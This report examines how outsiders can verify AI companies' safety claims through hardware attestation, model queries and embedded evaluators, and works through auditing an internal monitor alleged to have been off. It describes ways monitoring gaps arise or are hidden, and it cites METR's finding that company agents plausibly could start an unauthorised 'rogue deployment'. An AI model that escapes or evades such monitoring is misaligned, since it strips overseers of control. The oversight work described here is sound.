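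Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The prototype worked but produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), because the enclaves had to use general-purpose processors (CPUs). At the paper's own prices, the prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a ratio of about 48. The paper gives the cost as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but the second figure compares an unprotected CPU with a GPU.

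Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. They attribute the gap to the lower precision and a difference in context size. Their protocol can certify that the compressed model came from the full one. But a developer that audited the compressed model and sold the full one would again be testing a different version from the one in service, though this time customers would know.

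Protected GPUs should be far cheaper. Schnabl and colleagues expect a production version to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. Cai and colleagues measured a smaller overhead for everyday use without the audit protocol. On a single Nvidia H100 handling 64 requests at once, protection reduced the output of a similar Llama model by 2.9% and increased the time to the first token by 16%.

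Large models are harder to verify because they need many GPUs. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described protected GPUs as unable to share a workload, though it added that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would be able to. By September, *Beyond Training* (2026) rated attested inference as "near-term" and argued that companies could comply if a regulator required it within two or three years. It also noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented such a service. The main obstacle may therefore be that developers have little reason to offer it, since few customers ask for proof of which model they are using.

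### Whom the customer still has to trust

Newer designs extend attestation beyond a single model. *KNOX* (2026) signs a record of the weights, input and output for every model in a chain, so that nobody can replace one unnoticed. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies attestation to a safeguard, which is more relevant to somebody worried about a missing filter.

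In all of these designs, customers rely on the hardware manufacturer instead of the developer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as reliable as the list of approved hashes, which somebody has to keep up to date. Researchers have also found several ways to attack protected hardware. An auditor could run the same test on chips from different manufacturers and let readers decide which to trust, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that a flaw in any one of the chips could then leak the model.

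A mathematical proof could remove the need to trust the manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a system in which the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model and hidden settings. For each answer, the developer then proves that it holds a computation consistent with that commitment, without revealing the weights. To reduce overhead, the proof covers only a random sample of the computation. At the default thresholds, a provider could skip just under half the computation for every answer and still pass. Stricter thresholds need more samples, and even at a loose setting, one proof for a very small model took about 450 seconds on a GPU. Song, an independent researcher, lists several parts as unfinished, so attestation is more practical for now.

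### What each method can find

Attestation can show that a system has changed but not how serious the change is, since a new comma in the system prompt alters the hash just as a new model does. Querying can give some idea of how much the behaviour has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend using both, with attestation for important regulatory decisions and regular queries to look for drift.

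Neither querying a model nor attesting its hash would reveal weak security around the weights, because thieves could copy them from a server outside the attestation scheme. Nor would either method show that nobody ran an evaluation. Outsiders can't query a model that only staff use, and the developer decides whether to attest it. Finding these discrepancies requires examining the developer's records and questioning its staff.

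| Discrepancy | Querying the model | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs a different version from the one tested | Possible with saved answers from the tested version | Yes, if the evaluator recorded the tested version's hash |
| A stated safeguard is not active | Often, on services the tester can reach | Yes, if the hash covers the safeguard and its settings on that service |
| Security is weaker than stated | No | No |
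| The statement omits an internal deployment | No | No, unless the developer includes the model in the scheme |
| The developer skipped a promised procedure | No | No, though a signed result can prove that a particular test did run |
| New capabilities have overtaken the stated risk level | Partly, by repeating capability tests with better tools | No, although further training would change the hash |

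## Audits and evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside researchers work inside the companies with roughly employee access. These "embedded evaluators" could check things nobody can test from outside, such as whether a safeguard is running on a model that only staff use. Whether they can settle a particular report depends on which records they can see, whom they can question and what they can publish.

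### Checking a monitor that may have been off

Suppose a developer states in a risk report that an automated monitor reads every session in which staff use its newest unreleased model. An engineer reports that the monitor was off from 2 to 15 March, and an outside auditor has to check whether this is true.

The auditor first needs the exact wording of the claim and any exemptions from it. If the company had disclosed that one research team works without the monitor, and the engineer had seen only that team's sessions, there would be no discrepancy. The auditor should also ask the company at once to stop deleting logs. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they log all internal use and keep the logs for at least 30 days, and one, apparently Meta, said it does. A company that kept its logs for exactly 30 days would delete the first day of the gap on 1 April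 and the last on 14 April, so the logs could be gone before a slow internal investigation finished.

The auditor then has to find out which model the engineer means. Staff may know an internal model by a nickname that points to a new checkpoint every few days. The deployment log should show which checkpoint the nickname pointed to on each date and which servers ran it. Suppose the monitor covered one checkpoint and somebody moved the nickname to the next one on 2 March. After that, the monitoring team could truthfully say that its monitor had never stopped, although nobody was using the model it covered.

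The settings history records who changed what and when, but it shows only what the company meant to run. Start-up records are better evidence of what the servers actually loaded, and attested hardware would sign those records.

The most direct test is to count sessions. The servers log sessions for other purposes, such as dividing up computing costs, and the monitor records the sessions it has read. If the servers handled 280,000 sessions in the two weeks and the monitor read 210,000, it missed a quarter of them. The auditor can then check what the missed sessions have in common. If they all ran on one computing cluster, the monitor was off there and on everywhere else. The engineer would then be partly right, and the claim about "every session" would be false.

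A company may refuse to hand over complete records because the sessions contain trade secrets. The auditor can instead pick sessions at random from the servers' session list and ask for the monitor's record of each. If the monitor missed a share *f* of the sessions, a sample of *n* will include at least one missed session with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If staff use the model steadily, a complete monitor outage of 14 days in a 90-day quarter affects about 15.6% of sessions, and a sample of 18 from the whole quarter has a 95% chance of revealing it. If the monitor missed only 1% of sessions, the auditor would need a sample of 299 for the same chance.

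Auditors have to sample sessions from the servers' list. The monitor's own records include only the sessions it read, so an auditor who sampled from those would find nothing wrong, no matter how long the monitor had been off.

A missing record could also mean that the monitor read a session but failed to save the result. To check, the auditor can load the settings from 10 March into a test copy of the monitor and run sessions that should raise an alert. If the monitor's administrators can edit its logs, the auditor should compare those logs with a backup the administrators can't change. For security claims, the auditor would similarly want a list of people who can copy the model's files and a record of who did.

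Logs rarely show why a monitor stopped or who knew about it, so the auditor also has to interview staff. Interviews work best when the auditor questions the people on duty separately and before showing them the logs. Also interviewing several employees who had nothing to do with the monitor makes it harder for managers to work out who filed the report. Written answers from the company are a weaker substitute. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence in its tests of GPT-5. But such answers can be wrong, and Anthropic gave METR an incorrect one that year.

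Finally, the auditor needs the right to publish results the company dislikes. A finding such as "The monitor missed a quarter of sessions between 2 and 15 March" would be of little use to a thief or a competitor once the monitor is back on. If the company can remove such a finding, the public still has only the company's original claim.

### Reviews and tests before the pledges

In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic promised an external review of its Risk Reports "in certain circumstances". The reviewers must be experts without major conflicts of interest. They receive the report with few or no redactions and publish a review of Anthropic's reasoning and decisions. When Anthropic announced this in February 2026, none of its models yet required a review, though the company was running pilots.

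An external review of this kind can expose a bad argument but may not reveal facts that the report omits. Anthropic didn't consider its contractor platforms when it wrote the February Risk Report, so even a reviewer with the unredacted text would probably have had no reason to ask whether those platforms' filters were on.

METR has had more access. For a pilot exercise between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information, including how staff used the models. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.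 METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the group accepts no payment for this work, though developers supply access and tokens.

An evaluator with excellent access can still miss a discrepancy in a part of the company that nobody asked it to examine. METR's *Featured Research* lists two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, from October 2025 and March 2026, and a test of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, also from March 2026. METR published all three, and carried out the four-company exercise, while Anthropic's biological filters were off on the contractor platforms. None of this work was about biological weapons, so METR had no particular reason to look at those filters.

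Most outside testing is much narrower and takes place shortly before a model's release. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI said it had given outside testers a version of GPT-5.5 without filters or training to refuse harmful requests. The longest continuous access for any tester was more than two weeks. The UK AI Security Institute also received prototype safeguards and details of how the monitors work, which helped it look for weaknesses. Such testing helps evaluators judge how strong a safeguard is, but it wouldn't show whether OpenAI later switched the safeguard off.

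OpenAI lets testers publish freely about tests they run on the released model. Results from before the release fall under a nondisclosure agreement, and testers need OpenAI's approval to publish them. OpenAI shows testers its summaries of their work so that they can correct factual errors, but it has "the final say" over what its system cards contain. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its model cards, in which it publishes only high-level summaries. Anthropic seems to let testers publish after it has reviewed and possibly redacted their findings.

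A reader of an OpenAI system card therefore can't tell whether OpenAI left out important findings from the testers. This may do little harm in practice. METR published its own account of one pre-release test and reported that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. Some government testers also prefer to keep their full findings private. But a tester who finds that a published claim is false needs to be able to say so even if the company objects, and the contracts don't guarantee that.

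OpenAI also told the institute that outside safety tests finished only after broad internal deployment, which the survey defines as many teams having access for normal use. Google DeepMind apparently answered that its outside tests finished before such deployment. OpenAI staff could therefore have used the model widely for some time before the outside testers finished, and a safeguard could have been off during that period.

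Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument still seems right, because that information is in the company's records.

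### What came of the September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to embed independent evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies voluntarily pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR adds that evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on, which weakens their position in negotiations with the companies.

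Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's terms look promising for someone with a report about an internal monitor, but METR has not yet published anything from the arrangement that shows how they work in practice.

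OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the accord. The four have different tasks:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, including during internal use, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
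- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitors.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

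Altman had promised "employee-like access". In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit states plainly that its own access "is not comparable" to that. It can use a handful of models and review selected tests, transcripts and safety documents. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

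In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems fair, at least for now. OpenAI told NPR that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Transluce intends to follow its pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though the details aren't settled.

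### Taking the report to an embedded evaluator

The engineer with the report about the monitor might prefer to tell an evaluator who already works in the building, but this is difficult at OpenAI. According to NPR's account in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

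OpenAI has good reasons to control some of these conversations, because staff could accidentally reveal trade secrets or security details. But the rule makes an on-site outsider much less useful to an engineer who wants to report a discrepancy without management knowing. That engineer would do better to use the anonymous hotline or go to a regulator.

Staff may also be nervous about talking to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account, and outsiders don't know what the employees shared. Even if OpenAI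 is right, an engineer who has heard about the dismissals will probably want a written rule on what staff can tell an evaluator.

If the evaluators did hear about the monitor, the terms would affect what they could publish. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In this case, the session counts would establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These rules are reasonable, but readers may struggle to judge a finding when the evidence for it is missing.

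Transluce controls its own report, but its agreement forbids it to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, so it couldn't reveal that a monitor on such a model had been off. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its findings unredacted. That improves on OpenAI's ordinary reporting procedure, which gives employees no direct route to the committee, but the public would still not learn that the company's statement was wrong.

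The arrangements differ enough that "independent evaluation" conveys little without the terms:

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Timing | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External review under Anthropic's version 3.0 | Risk Report with few or no redactions | No major conflicts of interest | In certain circumstances; not yet required in February 2026 | Public review |
| METR at four companies | Internal models and some non-public information | Unpaid; companies supply access and tokens | February to March 2026; published in May | METR's own report, with redactions explained |
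| OpenAI's pre-release tests | Model without filters; reasoning on request | Varies by tester | Finished after broad internal deployment | Pre-release results need approval; OpenAI has final say over system card |
| Google DeepMind's pre-release tests | Model without the relevant filters | Paid, whatever the findings | Apparently finished before broad internal deployment | Company summary; company has final say |
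| METR at Anthropic | "Employee-like" | Unpaid | Since October 2026 | METR publishes its results |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Past financial ties unclear | Four months, announced in November 2026 | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and documents | Unpaid; OpenAI approves its staff | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Its own report, with nothing on internal-only models |

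### Levels of assurance

A company can call any of these arrangements an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole organisation, including its internal deployment, security and decision-making.

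Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as a baseline for developers of frontier AI. They recommend level 2, in which auditors use more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

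Roughly level 2 would probably be enough to check the report about the monitor if the gap was an honest mistake. Nobody would have had a reason to alter the servers' list of sessions, so comparing it with the monitor's records should reveal the gap. An executive who knew about the gap and had the logs rewritten would be much harder to catch. Few known discrepancies look deliberate, so audits could be useful well before anyone knows how to detect a determined fraud.

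Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. They suggest periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and continuous automated checks of things that change quickly, such as settings. An auditor who visits once a year and inspects only the current settings will miss a short gap, such as a monitor that was off for two weeks in March. An automated comparison of the two session counts could raise an alarm the same day.

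Many of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce and other organisations that assess AI companies, and would benefit if audits became standard. Their recommendations on how much to audit therefore deserve careful scrutiny, but the distinction between levels is useful whoever does the audits.

### Cost, secrecy and too few auditors

Settling one report need not be expensive, although auditing a whole AI company is. The check on the monitor would require access to two sets of records, a few interviews and perhaps some days of work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around a developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators then verify or falsify. This approach would suit reports of discrepancies, since each already identifies a claim that may be false.

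It also avoids much of the uncertainty in AI testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test's specific settings. That is a serious problem when judging whether a model is dangerous, but it matters far less when checking whether a monitor was on.

Companies can legitimately keep some information from the public, such as how a weapons filter works. This justifies redacting details and choosing auditors carefully, but it is a weaker reason to keep the records from auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms, and suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises.

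Financial ties can compromise auditors in less obvious ways than a bribe. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture may well meet that standard, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Goodfire's case at OpenAI is similar. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, and he thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work.

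In the 2026 survey, OpenAI named only METR and the US and UK government institutes as testers with no financial ties to it. Apollo was not on that list, although OpenAI listed it as having no governance ties. The answer was about earlier tests and doesn't cover Apollo's ties under the new agreement.

Evaluators that refuse payment avoid one kind of pressure, but they still need the company to invite them back, and they risk losing access if they publish an embarrassing finding. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want an independent body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Standard terms would probably help most with reports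 of discrepancies, because a company could no longer respond to an unwelcome finding by offering the next auditor less access.

There may not be enough auditors to choose from. METR didn't directly evaluate GPT-5.5, partly because it lacked capacity, and it now has assignments at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and he expects such a team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with the documents (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

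The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack supports him. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Small teams can still answer narrow questions well, and six people could easily check one monitor, though not every safeguard a company has described.

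A shortage of experts may also tempt auditors to check only paperwork. An auditor could confirm that the company has a monitoring policy, that an executive approved it and that somebody signs a form each month, even though the monitor is off. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Anthropic's annual outside review has a related weakness because it focuses on procedure. To verify a claim about a safeguard, the auditor should have to compare at least a sample of the company's records with what the systems did.

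### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has an allegation programme that takes reports from workers and the public. Its inspectors, including resident inspectors stationed at operating plants, can check these reports. NRC regulations require plant operators to give these inspectors immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's, and forbid plant staff from announcing an inspector's presence unless the inspector asks them to.

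A worker who reports that a safety pump was out of service for two weeks is in much the same position as the engineer with the monitor. The worker can speak to the resident inspector without the operator's approval, and the inspector can look up the maintenance records. The NRC sometimes asks the operator to investigate an allegation and then assesses the answer instead of inspecting independently, but the NRC makes that choice. At OpenAI, the company decides whom an embedded evaluator can interview and whether to grant requests for more records.

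The NRC's method would only partly transfer to AI companies. Its inspectors can compare a pump with detailed requirements in the plant's licence, but AI developers write their own frameworks and often leave them vague. An inspector at an AI company could still settle specific factual questions, such as whether a monitor ran on particular dates.

State law may eventually require some outside checks. Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028, and California plans a registry of auditors. How much either measure helps someone who reports a discrepancy will depend on whether auditors can inspect logs, speak to staff in private and publish a finding over the company's objection.
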